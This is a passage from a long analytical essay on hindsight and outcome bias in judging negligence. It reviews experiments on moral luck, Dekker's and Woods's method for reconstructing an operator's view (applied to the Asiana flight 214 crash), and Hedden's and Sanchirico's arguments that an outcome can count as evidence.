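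An earlier experiment in Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* described a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. When she returns, the boy is either standing where she left him or dead in the water. Participants put the chance of an accident at 59 percent on average if he had drowned and 47 percent if he had not. The drowning did not make them more inclined to think that the mother knew or believed an accident was likely, but it did make them more inclined to think that she *should* have believed it (*d* = 0.30), which is close to the legal meaning of negligence. An operator can therefore be judged more negligent because an accident happened, even if everyone accepts that he was unaware of the danger.

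Mediation analysis, like the drawbridge study, relies on correlations between answers that the same people gave within a few minutes of each other, so it cannot show which judgment came first. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues hold that people react to harm by wanting to blame someone, and then adjust their ratings of negligence to justify the blame. Kneer and Skoczeń asked about probability before blame, but their participants already knew the outcome when they answered the first question. Experiments that change the probability or the negligence itself provide better evidence, and Kneer and Skoczeń did this in later attempts to reduce the effect.

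### Putting the two outcomes side by side

These results don't yet show that the participants made an error. Most people may think that the outcome *ought* to count when they judge how likely a flood was or how much blame someone deserves. Kneer and Skoczeń point out that a judgment is biased only relative to some standard, and they used people's own considered views as the standard. Someone who thinks the outcome matters to blame should still blame the unlucky farmer more after reading about both farmers together. If the difference disappears in that comparison, where only luck separates the two, the person did not think that luck mattered, and the original difference was a mistake in applying their own idea of blame.

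In the second experiment, 84 people saw both versions, with Ms Russel as the farmer in one and Ms Miller in the other. The difference in objective probability was no longer statistically significant. Small differences remained for the farmers' reasons, negligence and recklessness. The effect fell from *d* = 0.70 to 0.49 for blame and from 1.18 to 0.63 for punishment. About four in five participants gave the two farmers the same negligence rating, and about as many gave probabilities within five points of each other.

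Kneer and Machery had run the same test with the two mothers, and with two toymakers who use paint without testing it, though its supplier has a history of lead contamination. In every story, most people blamed the lucky and the unlucky person equally, but people agreed much less about punishment.

| Story | Source | Gave both the same blame | Gave both the same punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lodgings | Kneer and Skoczeń | More than 60% | 49% |
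| Speeding through a junction | Kneer and Skoczeń | 86% | 48% |
| Child left beside a bath | Kneer and Machery | 87% | 64% |
| Untested toy paint | Kneer and Machery | 83% | 55% |

Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the outcome effect on judgments of probability, negligence and blame is a bias. They also conclude that people do consider the outcome relevant to punishment, and that only the part of that effect that disappears when people compare cases may be an error.

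The conclusion is well supported for probability and negligence, where little of the effect survives. It is less certain for blame, because an effect of 0.49 is not small. Kneer and Skoczeń attribute this effect to a minority, about a quarter of participants across the farmer and driver stories, but a quarter of a twelve-person jury is three people. By the logic of the test, participants who still blame the unlucky person more after a direct comparison show that the outcome is part of their idea of blame. Kneer and Skoczeń concede that some stubborn biases might survive a comparison, but if so, the test cannot distinguish a stubborn bias from a sincere conviction.

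The comparison also may not reveal what people really think. People who see two stories that differ only in their endings can guess what is being tested, and may give matching answers to look consistent. Kneer and Machery also asked 121 people about the principle alone, without stories, so these people had no earlier answers to match. About three quarters agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally to blame, and just over half agreed that they deserve equal punishment. But the question described the difference in outcomes as "due entirely to matters of chance beyond their control", which strongly hints at the expected answer. In the replication of Baron and Hershey's surgery case, by contrast, most people who had read a single ending did not say that the outcome should be ignored.

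The 0.70 and 0.49 come from different designs, so they are not on quite the same scale. Kneer and Skoczeń later pooled the farmer and driver stories and tested the decrease directly. It was statistically significant for negligence, blame, punishment and both kinds of probability, but not for recklessness.

Kneer and Machery accept that it might be rational in some sense to think an accident more likely once it has happened, but negligence must be judged from the position before the accident. A court therefore doesn't need to know what most people mean by probability. A juror who knows that Joel and Mara did the same thing in the same circumstances, but rates Joel as more negligent, has broken the court's rule, whatever the juror's own idea of negligence. The side-by-side test matters more for blame outside the courtroom, where no statute sets the standard.

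### When nobody says how careful the person was

A rival explanation is that people use the outcome to fill in facts that a short story leaves out about how careful the person was. For example, readers are not told whether Ms Russel checked the forecast, and a reader who learns that three people drowned may suppose that she did not.

Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, tested this with a story about a driver, Cynthia, who is taking her two brothers home. The younger one asks her to drive through a large pile of leaves at the side of the road. She does, and feels two bumps. The pile contains either large sticks or two hidden children, who die instantly. The basic version gives no information about how careful she was. Other versions make her negligent or, in the first of two studies, reckless. In another she is not negligent, because she has to drive into the leaves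 to prevent a collision.

When the story didn't say how careful Cynthia was, the outcome greatly affected how much punishment people wanted. In the first study, which had 343 participants, 36 of the 42 people who read about the sticks wanted no punishment, while 30 of the 40 who read about the children wanted her jailed for at least a year. But people who weren't told how careful she was rated her about as negligent as people who were told she was negligent. The difference was not statistically significant in the first study and was slight in the second, which had 341 participants. In both studies, people rated the driver who was avoiding a collision as far less negligent, so they seem to assume carelessness unless they are told otherwise.

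The experiments also address Alicke's objection, because Nobes and Martin varied Cynthia's negligence themselves. This strongly affected blame, so ratings of negligence cannot merely be excuses for blame people have already assigned. The outcome affected blame only slightly, and the analysis traced this effect mainly to perceived negligence.

According to Nobes and Martin, most people punish severely when, and only when, the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad. In the second study, 50 of 60 people would have jailed Cynthia when she was negligent and killed the children, and nobody would have jailed her when she was negligent but hit sticks. But some people still wanted her jailed when she was not negligent and the children died (14 of 41 in the first study and 10 of 57 in the second), so "only when" is too strong.

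Missing information cannot fully explain why bad outcomes raise judged negligence. If it did, the outcome should stop mattering once people are told how careful Cynthia was. In the first study, the children's deaths raised her perceived negligence, and Nobes and Martin found no sign that the size of this effect depended on what people had read about her care. In the second study, the size of the effect depended slightly on that information.

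Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, found a case where the outcome did not significantly affect judgments. Peter Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs while his family is away, and finds a stranger named Drake in his daughter's bedroom. In their second experiment, with 241 participants, Drake is either a burglar who escapes unhurt or the daughter's boyfriend, who dies. When Garmess attacked with a gun or a baseball bat, people judged him more negligent, more blameworthy and much more deserving of punishment if the boyfriend died. When he was unarmed and only called out, and Drake was frightened and fell down the stairs, the outcome had no significant effect on any of these judgments. Only about 80 people read the unarmed versions, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the result suggests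 that a bad outcome makes judgments harsher mainly when the person's conduct is already open to criticism, as Joel's glance at the floor would be.

Nobes and colleagues also offer a new account of why the outcome affects judged negligence. Readers who learn that Drake was a burglar probably assumed so from the start, and may never consider that he could be anyone else. Readers who learn that he was the boyfriend realize that Garmess might have shot an innocent visitor and could have shouted a warning first. They revise their opinion of Garmess because they have learned something relevant, and Nobes and colleagues consider this reasonable rather than hindsight bias.

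This account also fits the evidence from the side-by-side experiments. Someone who reads both endings has both possibilities in mind for both people, and so has no reason to judge them differently. Kneer and Skoczeń took the fall in effect size as a sign of bias, but Nobes and colleagues would expect the same fall from sensible readers who have received the same information.

Even so, this kind of updating does not justify judging the unlucky person more harshly than the lucky one. Whether Garmess should have considered that the stranger might be innocent does not depend on who the stranger turned out to be. If he should have, readers of the burglar version overlooked a risk he took and were too lenient. If the possibility was too remote for him to consider, readers of the other version judged him by knowledge they got only from the outcome. One group is wrong about what he could foresee,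 but the experiment cannot show which. Nobes and Martin lean towards the view that readers were too lenient, at least for punishment, where they think the main anomaly is that negligent people escape it when they happen to do no harm.

The updating account is also less convincing for floods than for Garmess. Ms Russel's river had flooded two years earlier, and she had paid for protection before, so readers of both versions had reason to think of a flood. The students in the drawbridge study heard half an hour of evidence about floods, whether or not their version included one. They also knew what the city had been told and what it had decided, so they had little to guess about how careful it had been. The drawbridge study is therefore the hardest of these cases to explain without hindsight bias, although its groups were small.

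Joel's case lies somewhere between Garmess and the drawbridge. People who hear about Joel will find it hard not to picture a man changing a tyre on the hard shoulder, a possibility that might never occur to people who read only about Mara's drift. Knowing about the man helps people judge how careless Joel was only if a driver on that road should have considered that someone might be there before looking down.

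## The human-factors case for reconstructing the operator's view

An investigator has to find out what Joel knew, could see and was trying to do before deciding whether he should have considered that someone might be on the hard shoulder. Human-factors researchers including David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker think that investigators often skip this work. They think these investigators judge the operator by what the accident has since revealed, and so never learn why a competent person did something that now looks foolish.

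### Bounded and local rationality

The idea of local rationality goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1957 that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the size of the problems. Nobody can weigh every option against all the evidence, so people use simplified methods that usually work well enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) combined it with the computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that people use what they know to pursue their goals. On this view, an operator's actions are "rational, though possibly erroneous" from the operator's own position.

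A fault in a nuclear plant illustrates the case for reconstructing the operator's view. In some reactors, a tube can burst and let radioactive cooling water into a part of the plant that should be free of it. Operators can normally identify the burst from radiation readings there. But if the electricity has just failed, nothing carries radiation to the sensors, and the operators must work from pressures and water levels that fit several other faults. Experienced crews take longer to diagnose this version, both in simulators and in real accidents. A reviewer who already knows about the burst tube may notice only that the operators were slow.

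Woods and colleagues conclude that people who have little time and incomplete evidence shouldn't be judged against ideal reasoning. They don't conclude from this that machines should take over. Computers also have limited memory and speed, and some ideal methods of weighing evidence need more computation than any machine can supply.

### "Human error" as the start of an inquiry

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, contrasts two views of error. In the old view, systems are basically safe and unreliable people cause most accidents. In the new view, which Dekker defends, an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere, such as a confusing display or a schedule that nobody can keep safely. An investigator who concludes "human error" therefore still has to explain why the error happened.

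Woods and colleagues doubt that "human error" is a well-defined kind of behaviour. They describe attributing error after the event as "fundamentally a social and psychological process". For example, an anaesthetist may notice a hint of a problem in a patient's history. Further tests would probably find nothing, and they would delay the operation, cost money and annoy the surgeon. Skipping them is ordinary practice in a hospital that rewards speed. If the patient is then harmed, reviewers can easily call the omission an error without mentioning the pressures that made it routine.

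Operators of automation can be in a worse position. Woods and colleagues describe computer systems that diagnose a fault and advise a person who remains responsible for the result. That person is judged wrong for rejecting advice that turns out to be correct, for following advice that turns out to be bad, or for rightly distrusting the machine but then failing to solve the problem alone. A critic who knows the outcome can always point to the choice the operator should have made, but the operator had to choose without knowing how reliable the machine was on that occasion.

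There is also a practical reason to look beyond the individual. If an airline dismisses a pilot who misread a display before a crash, the next pilot will have the same display. The first pilot's action still helped cause the crash. An action can be both a cause of an accident and a symptom of bad design, and the slogan that error is "not a cause" obscures this.

### How hindsight enters an investigation

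Dekker describes several habits that lead investigators to view an accident as outsiders who know the outcome. One is listing what the operator could have done. After an airliner crashed in a sudden change of wind at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, investigators wrote in the official report that it could have flown through if the crew had held the nose at a certain angle, set a certain thrust and raised the wheels on schedule. Dekker accepts that such statements can help to prevent the next accident, but objects that they don't explain why the crew did what they did. They also make continuous work look like a series of separate choices, each made wrongly.

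Negligence law needs statements of this sort. In the barge case, Hand had to ask whether an attendant could have saved the cargo. A court can properly ask whether a precaution would have worked, but whether the operator had any reason to take it at the time is a separate question.

Investigators also combine scattered evidence into a single pattern. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The official report attributed the crew's mistakes partly to haste, and quoted the captain asking to keep the speed up and the first officer saying ten minutes later that they would have to "scramble to get down". Dekker objects that each remark had its own context and that much happened between them. Once the investigators had settled on haste as the theme, they could search half an hour of recorded flight for remarks that fitted it.

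It is easy to treat cues from instruments the same way. Before the crash, the aircraft had turned left towards the mountains. Boeing, its manufacturer, listed everything in the cockpit that would have indicated the turn, including a curved path on the map display, a displaced course needle and the angle of bank. The pilots had these cues on separate instruments, among many others, while they were doing something else, but to someone reading the list they look like one unmistakable warning.

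Dekker borrows a distinction between available and observable data from Woods and colleagues. Data are available if an investigator can show they were physically present, and observable if a person with the operator's tasks, goals and expectations could have noticed and understood them. The worn lane marking on Joel's bend was available to any driver, but a driver who had never heard that the software depended on such markings had little reason to pay attention to it.

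Written rules can mislead in a similar way. The Cali investigators noted that a pilot had broken procedure by making a computer entry without checking it or getting the other pilot's approval. Dekker replies that an investigator can nearly always find some rule that the operator broke, because practice differs from written guidance on uneventful days too. Where no rule fits, the investigator can still fault the operator for lacking "good airmanship". To show that a breach explains an accident, an investigator would have to know how often crews commit the same breach and land safely.

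Some of Dekker's claims about hindsight go beyond the evidence. He writes that people who know an outcome was bad can no longer look objectively at the behaviour that led to it, and cites Fischhoff. But Fischhoff found a modest average shift among students, which is far from showing that objectivity is impossible. Experiments on investigators need to be considered separately. Woods and colleagues are wary of explaining disasters by biases found in college students doing artificial tasks, and their caution applies equally to hindsight bias.

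### Dekker's five steps

Dekker's alternative is a procedure for getting from the raw record of an accident to an explanation that other people can check.

1. Write down what happened, in order, in the language of the work. The list includes remarks, actions and changes in the machine, including those it made by itself. It leaves out psychological terms; even "decision" and "diagnosis" cover too much behaviour at this stage.
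2. Divide the events into episodes if the sequence is long, and explain why the account starts where it does. No accident has a natural beginning.
3. Work out how the situation looked and changed during each episode, and set the readings from the machine beside what people were doing.
4. Identify what people were trying to achieve, what they were attending to and which of their knowledge they were using. This separates the data they could observe from the data that were merely available.
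5. Describe the same events again in psychological terms, and link each term to particular evidence from the first step.

The last step guards against the common shortcut of giving a mistake a technical name instead of explaining it. For example, an investigator who writes that a pilot "lost situation awareness" when he misjudged a distance has not explained why he misjudged it.

### Asiana flight 214

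Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reprints long passages of the report, and Gregor (2013), in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation*, transcribes the cockpit recording. Together, these sources contain enough information to try Dekker's procedure.

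A captain training on the 777 flew the approach. He had 9,684 flight hours, but only about 33 in the 777 (Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*). An instructor with more than 3,000 hours in the aircraft sat beside him, supervising a trainee for the first time. A first officer watched from a seat behind them. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service. *Operational Factors*, a set of slides for the NTSB's board meeting, reports that outside a simulator the trainee had never flown a visual approach without that beam, and that he felt stressed about doing so.

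A reasonable place to start an account of the crash is four and a half minutes before impact, when a controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots and hold that speed until five nautical miles from the runway. An account could also start earlier, with the trainee's schooling, or later, with the button he pressed less than a minute and a half before the crash. After the controller's instruction, the crew had trouble losing height. The autopilot was in a mode that controlled speed by raising or lowering the nose, so when the trainee selected a lower speed, the nose came up and the descent slowed to about 300 feet per minute. He then selected a descent of 1,000 feet per minute, which was too slow to get back to the correct slope.

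The instructor remarked that they seemed a little high, and the trainee steepened the descent but eased it again while they were still several hundred feet above the slope. Five miles out, they were about 400 feet too high. Test pilots later tried the approach from this point in a simulator and could not get the aircraft settled by 500 feet, as Asiana required, without descending faster than the airline allowed. The crew were in a difficult position before anything happened to the autothrottle, the system that moves the thrust levers to control engine power.

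In the next episode, the trainee unknowingly switched off automatic speed control. As a routine preparation, he had set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to which the aircraft should climb if he abandoned the landing. Then, 84 seconds before impact, he selected a mode called "flight level change", apparently to descend faster. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, below the selected altitude, so the system began a climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Overriding the autothrottle in this mode switches it to another mode, called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them, so only the pilots were now controlling the speed.

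The word HOLD appeared at the top of the display in front of each pilot, with a green box around it for ten seconds. During that time the pilots were talking about the target speed and the flight directors, which show a pilot how to steer, and none of the three men noticed the change. The NTSB called this "not surprising", because research shows that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones. HOLD was also familiar. In Gregor's transcript, the instructor reads it aloud about eight minutes before the crash, earlier in the descent, when it was harmless.

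The table follows Dekker's third step by setting the aircraft's state beside the crew's words and actions. The lights in the table are a row of four beside the runway. Two white and two red mean the aircraft is on the correct slope, and more red means it is too low.

| Seconds before impact | Aircraft and indications | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | Levers reach idle; HOLD appears | Instructor mentions the flight director |
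| 35 | 500 feet, 137 knots; three white lights, one red; engines near idle | Trainee calls for the landing checklist |
| 30 | About 400 feet, 134 knots; two white, two red | Instructor says they are on the glide path |
| 18 | 200 feet, about 120 knots; four red | Instructor says "it's low" soon afterwards |
| 11 | 124 feet, 114 knots; warning chime sounds | Nobody speaks for about three seconds |
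| 7 | About 90 feet | Instructor pushes the levers forward |

The crew's expectations explain much of the right-hand column. The trainee told investigators he believed the autothrottle was always working and would keep the selected speed even after a pilot had moved the levers by hand. He also thought it would add full power if the speed fell too low, which is how he understood a similar protection to work on the Airbus he had flown before.

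His training had encouraged this belief. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Cox, the NTSB investigator who examined how the crew operated the aircraft, explains that the 777's autothrottle normally "wakes up" if the speed gets too low. Simulator sessions demonstrated this feature without showing that HOLD disables it. Boeing's manual contained this information, but Cox judged it less than clear.

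Other pilots had the same misunderstanding. Investigators asked four Asiana instructors what the autothrottle would do after a similar sequence of actions, and only two knew that it would go into HOLD. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, wrote that a government test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed in 2010 when a Boeing 787, which uses nearly the same logic, failed to maintain its speed. Boeing then clarified the 787's manuals but not the 777's. FlightGlobal reported that the head of training at a large 777 operator told the NTSB that the feature was not widely known. But some pilots knew it well enough to nickname it the "FLCH trap", according to Informa Markets.

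The NTSB's own term "expectancy" is a good candidate for the final step. It means the crew monitored the speed less closely because they expected the machine to maintain it, and one can trace that expectation to interviews, training materials and the mistaken beliefs of other pilots. The NTSB also listed workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Elsewhere, the NTSB takes the shortcut Dekker warns about. The trainee eased the descent too early, and the NTSB wrote that this "indicated a lack of awareness" of the aircraft's position and of cues that could have alerted the crew. That restates the mistake without explaining why two experienced captains thought 1,000 feet per minute was enough.

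### Two accounts of the moment at 500 feet

Cox's article contains both kinds of account. He finds it hard to understand why nobody acted sooner, since the day was clear, the runway was in full view and several indications showed that the aircraft was getting low and slow. He writes that the crew would have landed safely if they had only pushed the thrust up to its normal setting at 500 feet. AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that Boeing likewise cited "numerous cues", visual and tactile, that should have led the crew to abandon the landing. This account is true. Asiana's rules required a stable approach by 500 feet, and this one was unstable because the engines were near idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700.

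A reconstruction begins with what the trainee could see at that moment. He had been too high and too fast for several minutes, but now the lights showed him only slightly above the slope and his speed was the 137 knots he had selected, so to him the approach was back on target. The thrust levers were at idle, but a working autothrottle would also have kept them at or near idle until then, because the aircraft had been flying faster than its target speed. Neither the levers nor the falling speed had yet given him reason to doubt that the autothrottle was working.

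Continuing the approach was also common, though a common decision can still be dangerous. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB's figure that crews continue to a landing in about 97 percent of unstable approaches.

Evidence against the trainee's belief accumulated over the next 24 seconds, after which the aircraft probably could not have climbed away. He was watching the lights during that time, and he recalled thinking that if all four turned red he would fail the flight and be embarrassed, so he raised the nose. That would have been a reasonable way to stop sinking if the autothrottle had been adding power, but the engines were at idle, so the aircraft lost more speed.

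The reconstruction explains the instructor's behaviour less well. He recalled seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet and wondering whether the autothrottle was working, but he did not move the levers for another 11 seconds. The NTSB attributed the delay to surprise, poor communication and confusion over roles. It noted that he had never supervised a trainee on a regular flight while a more experienced instructor watched him. This makes his hesitation easier to understand, but he had already noticed the danger, so the difficulty of seeing it no longer excuses him.

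The NTSB named four probable causes, all of them things the crew did or failed to do. It listed the automation's complexity, and the poor description of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, only as contributing factors. Wings Magazine reported that investigators counted 20 to 30 errors by the pilots. The NTSB's recommendations were broader than its probable causes. It asked for better training and documentation on the 777's autothrottle modes and, in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to Asiana, for more manual flying.

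A statement about what could have happened can be useful for making recommendations. If both flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed. The instructor left his on. That hardly explains the crash, since Boeing's manuals did not mention this effect and he had no reason to think the switch mattered. But the NTSB could use the effect to recommend that pilots turn both switches off in such approaches.

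### Objections and replies

A critic can object that a patient enough investigator could make any act look sensible. Dekker invites this objection when he writes that what people do must make sense to them at the time, or they would not do it. Stated so broadly, the principle applies to a drunk driver as well as a careful one, and an investigator learns nothing from it about either.

Woods and colleagues partly answer this. An act that made sense to the operator may still have been mistaken, so calling it locally rational is not praise. Investigators who apply the principle look for the knowledge and goals behind the act, and evidence can show that a particular account of them is wrong. For example, the claim that the trainee trusted the autothrottle would be weaker if the recording had captured him reading HOLD aloud and worrying about the speed, or if every other 777 pilot had known not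 to trust it.

The same kind of checking can count against a crew. Asiana required pilots to announce mode changes, and the trainee did not announce the one that led to HOLD. In Gregor's transcript, he announces "flight level change" twice in the previous ten minutes, so he was already following the rule that morning, although Dekker might call it a rule dug up after the event. A fair reconstruction has to explain why he departed from the rule, perhaps because he was busy with the flaps and an aircraft that was too high, and cannot dismiss it as irrelevant.

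A related objection is that nobody can refute the finished reconstruction. Dekker accuses the Cali investigators of picking evidence to fit the theme of haste, but an investigator of his own school could do the same with a theme such as "expectancy" or "production pressure". He admits that any reconstruction remains a "fictional story", open to revision. His safeguard is to document each step from raw events to concepts so that others can follow and dispute it. He also quotes Woods's test that a good account must resolve every known anomaly.

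Those safeguards can expose a bad account, but they may not decide between two good ones. Putting other people in the same situation, as the studies of nuclear crews did, provides stronger evidence. For flight 214, the simulator trial confirmed that the approach was difficult from five miles out, but it did not test whether other pilots would notice HOLD. The interviews are weaker evidence because the pilots described their beliefs after a fatal crash, when they knew the outcome and had reasons to present themselves well. The other instructors were also questioned afterwards, and at least one had learned only since the accident that HOLD removes the protection against low speed. Fewer of them may have understood the system beforehand than their answers suggest.

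The most serious objection is that reconstruction removes accountability. Woods and colleagues raise it themselves in a parable at the front of their book. An operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some enlightened people blame the managers and designers instead. The managers and designers protest that they had deadlines and budgets and did not know what would happen. A small voice adds, "And remember you have the benefit of hindsight." The enlightened people have no answer. If limited knowledge excuses the pilot, it can also excuse Boeing's engineers, who, according to Cox, created HOLD to give pilots more control.

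The psychologist James Reason, on whose work both Dekker and Woods draw, argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that a culture entirely without blame is neither feasible nor desirable, because a small proportion of unsafe acts are reckless enough to deserve punishment. He also suspected that the search for remote organisational causes had gone too far. Albright, a pilot, agrees with Sumwalt that Boeing's manuals were at fault, but does not think this excuses the crew for failing to fly the aircraft. Cox holds that the crew's first duty was to correct the flight path, regardless of why the autothrottle stopped working.

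Dekker would have to reply that explaining an act is different from excusing it. His paper is about learning why accidents happen, and most of it is compatible with holding people to account afterwards. Woods and colleagues also offer a principle for doing so, that responsibility should go with the authority to act. By that principle, a designer who had years to foresee a confusing mode may bear more responsibility than a pilot who had seconds to detect it. Woods and colleagues concede that researchers like themselves are not neutral, since they want organisations to change and their findings can end up in lawsuits over who must pay.

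Reconstruction can inform a judgment of negligence but cannot settle it. It shows the operator's position, including how hard the danger was to notice, but not how much a reasonable person in that position should have known. The trainee on flight 214 told investigators that he was not confident he understood the automation and thought he needed to study it more. That statement could be used to blame the airline for letting him fly, or to blame him for relying on a system he was not sure he understood.

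## The case that an outcome is legitimate evidence

A reconstruction depends on the record, and most accidents leave gaps in it. The recorder on flight 214 captured the pilots' words but not what the trainee believed about the autothrottle, so investigators had to ask him after the crash. Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that the outcome can help fill such gaps. If they are right, a juror who thinks worse of Joel after hearing about the dead man may be reasoning well.

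### What the operator may have known

Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), imagines a juror in a case about a dangerous stretch of railway track. She must judge how probable a derailment was on the evidence available beforehand, and her estimate is higher if she knows that a train derailed. Psychologists usually regard this as an error. Evidence can mislead, so an event may happen even though nobody had good reason to expect it, and the derailment does not change how strongly the earlier evidence pointed to one. Hedden accepts both points but argues that the juror is unsure how strongly that evidence pointed to a derailment, and that the derailment gives her information about this.

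His definition makes this uncertainty explicit. Let *H* be the claim that the train derails, and let *S* be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the railway company's evidence supported *H*. The juror doesn't know *S*, but she thinks some values more probable than others. She shows hindsight bias if learning *H* makes her more confident that *S* was above some threshold *t*:

P(*S* > *t* | *H*) > P(*S* > *t*).

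In an alternative version, she shows it if learning *H* raises her expected value of *S*, which is the average of the possible values *n*, each weighted by its probability:

Σ *n* × P(*S* = *n* | *H*) > Σ *n* × P(*S* = *n*).

The derailment changes her estimate of *S* but not *S* itself, just as learning that a stranger has grandchildren might change her estimate of his age.

Suppose first that she knows nothing about the company's evidence. True statements cannot logically imply a false one, so the derailment lets her rule out that the company had proof it would not happen. Evidence also points towards the truth more often than away from it, and it is hard to deny this without doubting everything. The derailment therefore makes it more likely that the company had signs of danger. Hedden allows an exception for a world in which a demon plants false clues, where the derailment would make such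 signs less likely.

Participants in experiments know much more than this. In the study behind the railway example, Reid Hastie and colleagues gave participants expert testimony on possible causes, an official declaration that the track was hazardous, and the company's appeal against it. Hedden replies that a long-serving railway employee has seen things that no short briefing can convey, and that the derailment is evidence of what those things were.

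The argument needs care when the person's job is to prevent the event. A juror who learns of a crash learns both that there was danger and that nobody averted it. Suppose that half of all drifts come with a clear warning, and that 5 percent of drivers who get the warning crash, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 drifts, there will be 25 crashes with a warning and 100 without. A juror who learns of a crash should therefore lower the probability that the driver had a warning from 50 percent to 20 percent. Hedden's inference is safer when everyone already knows that the person did nothing. In his other example, a therapist hears a patient describe violent thoughts about someone and does not report them. If the patient then attacks that person, the signs in the consulting room were probably stronger than a written summary suggests.

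### What the known facts supported

Hedden also argues that the outcome can be informative even when the judge has all the evidence the operator had, because people can be unsure what a body of evidence supports. He imagines an analyst who is working from raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 99.9 percent chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1 percent. The analyst cannot tell which is right and so is 50 percent confident that a particular exposed person will get the cancer. If that person does, the analyst should become almost certain that the version giving 99.9 percent was correct, even though the data have not changed.

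Accident cases often require people to weigh one kind of evidence against another, though they seldom depend on a forgotten formula. Before the crash, an engineer might have argued that Joel's software would fail on a bend with worn markings, even though it had a clean record. A juror unsure how much weight to give a plausible theory against a good record should give the theory more after the crash. Hedden makes the same point about simplicity and fit with the data, which can favour different hypotheses.

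He supports the argument with the fact that probabilistic relevance is symmetric. P(*A* | *B*) is greater than P(*A*) exactly when P(*B* | *A*) is greater than P(*B*), because both mean that *A* and *B* occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Most philosophers who have written on the subject accept that if you learn your evidence supports a claim more strongly than you had thought, you should become more confident of the claim. If so, learning that the claim is true should make you more confident that the support was strong.

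A critic can object that a perfectly rational person would never be unsure what the evidence supports, since reasoning alone can settle it. Hedden answers with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticeable slips in logic in 99 percent of people. She would be unreasonable to remain certain of the proof. Hedden does not claim that this case settles the matter, but that hardly matters for judging accidents, because jurors are not perfect reasoners. If they are unsure what the evidence showed, it is sensible for them to adjust their view in light of the outcome.

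An invented example shows how large the adjustment should be. A juror thinks that the chance of a lane-keeping system failing on a certain bend was either 1 percent or 10 percent, and considers the two equally likely. The expected chance is halfway between them, 5.5 percent. Then the system fails. A failure is ten times as likely if the chance was 10 percent, so the odds are now ten to one in favour of the higher figure, and the expected chance is

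(1 × 1% + 10 × 10%) / 11 ≈ 9.2%.

If the system had worked, the expected chance would have fallen only slightly, to 5.3 percent. A rational juror can therefore learn much more from a failure than from an uneventful trip, and two groups of rational people who read different endings would give different answers.

But suppose reliable records of a very large number of trips round that bend establish the chance as 1 percent. A juror who then raises the estimate to 9 percent because of the outcome is wrong, since an event with a 1 percent chance still happens about once in a hundred times.

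Hedden calls his defence partial. People may change their judgments more than the outcome justifies. They may also change them because they want a definite answer or want to protect their self-esteem, and these motives are not evidence. He has shown that some change is often reasonable, but not that the changes psychologists measure are reasonable.

### From the danger to what someone knew about it

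The 9.2 percent is an estimate of how dangerous the bend was, not necessarily of the danger Joel could foresee. If he knew no more than the juror did beforehand, the right estimate for him was 5.5 percent, however the trip ended.

Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, works out when a juror may use an accident to infer what the defendant believed about the danger. He does not defend people who misjudge their own earlier views, such as the fleet manager who wrote 5 percent and remembers 20. But he argues that the outcome is useful for judging what someone else knew if that person may have been in a position to know about the danger and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. The juror first infers from the accident that the danger was probably greater than it seemed. If the defendant's beliefs tended to follow the real danger, the juror can then infer that the defendant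 probably thought it was greater too. A manufacturer that tested its own product is a natural example of such a defendant.

He illustrates this with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other holds the reverse. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball, shows it only to the first group of people, and puts it back. A second group knows that this happened but not what colour the ball was, so it should think red and black equally likely. The experimenter then draws another ball in front of everybody, and it is red. The second group should now be 75 percent confident that the urn is the mostly red one. It should also think it more likely that the first group saw a red ball:

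0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

In Sanchirico's comparison, the public draw is a microwave oven blowing up in a customer's flat, and the private draw is what happened in the manufacturer's laboratory.

In the same example, this inference is modest. The second group's confidence in the red urn rises by 25 points, from 50 percent to 75. Its estimate of how confident the *first* group was before the public draw should rise only from 50 percent to about 56, because the first group may well have seen a black ball. Jurors who raised their estimate of what a defendant foresaw by as much as their estimate of the danger would, in this example, raise it four times as much as they should. If the first group had written down the colour and shown it to everyone, the public draw would add nothing to the estimate of that group's confidence. Sanchirico likewise says that the outcome is a proxy for what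 defendants knew, and is worthless to someone who already has that information.

He also says jurors may adjust too little for what a well-informed defendant must have known, and hindsight bias may happen to make up the difference. If so, removing the bias would make verdicts worse. He presents no data showing that jurors do adjust too little, so this possibility is a reason to measure the legitimate adjustment, not to leave the bias alone.

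### Outcomes in court

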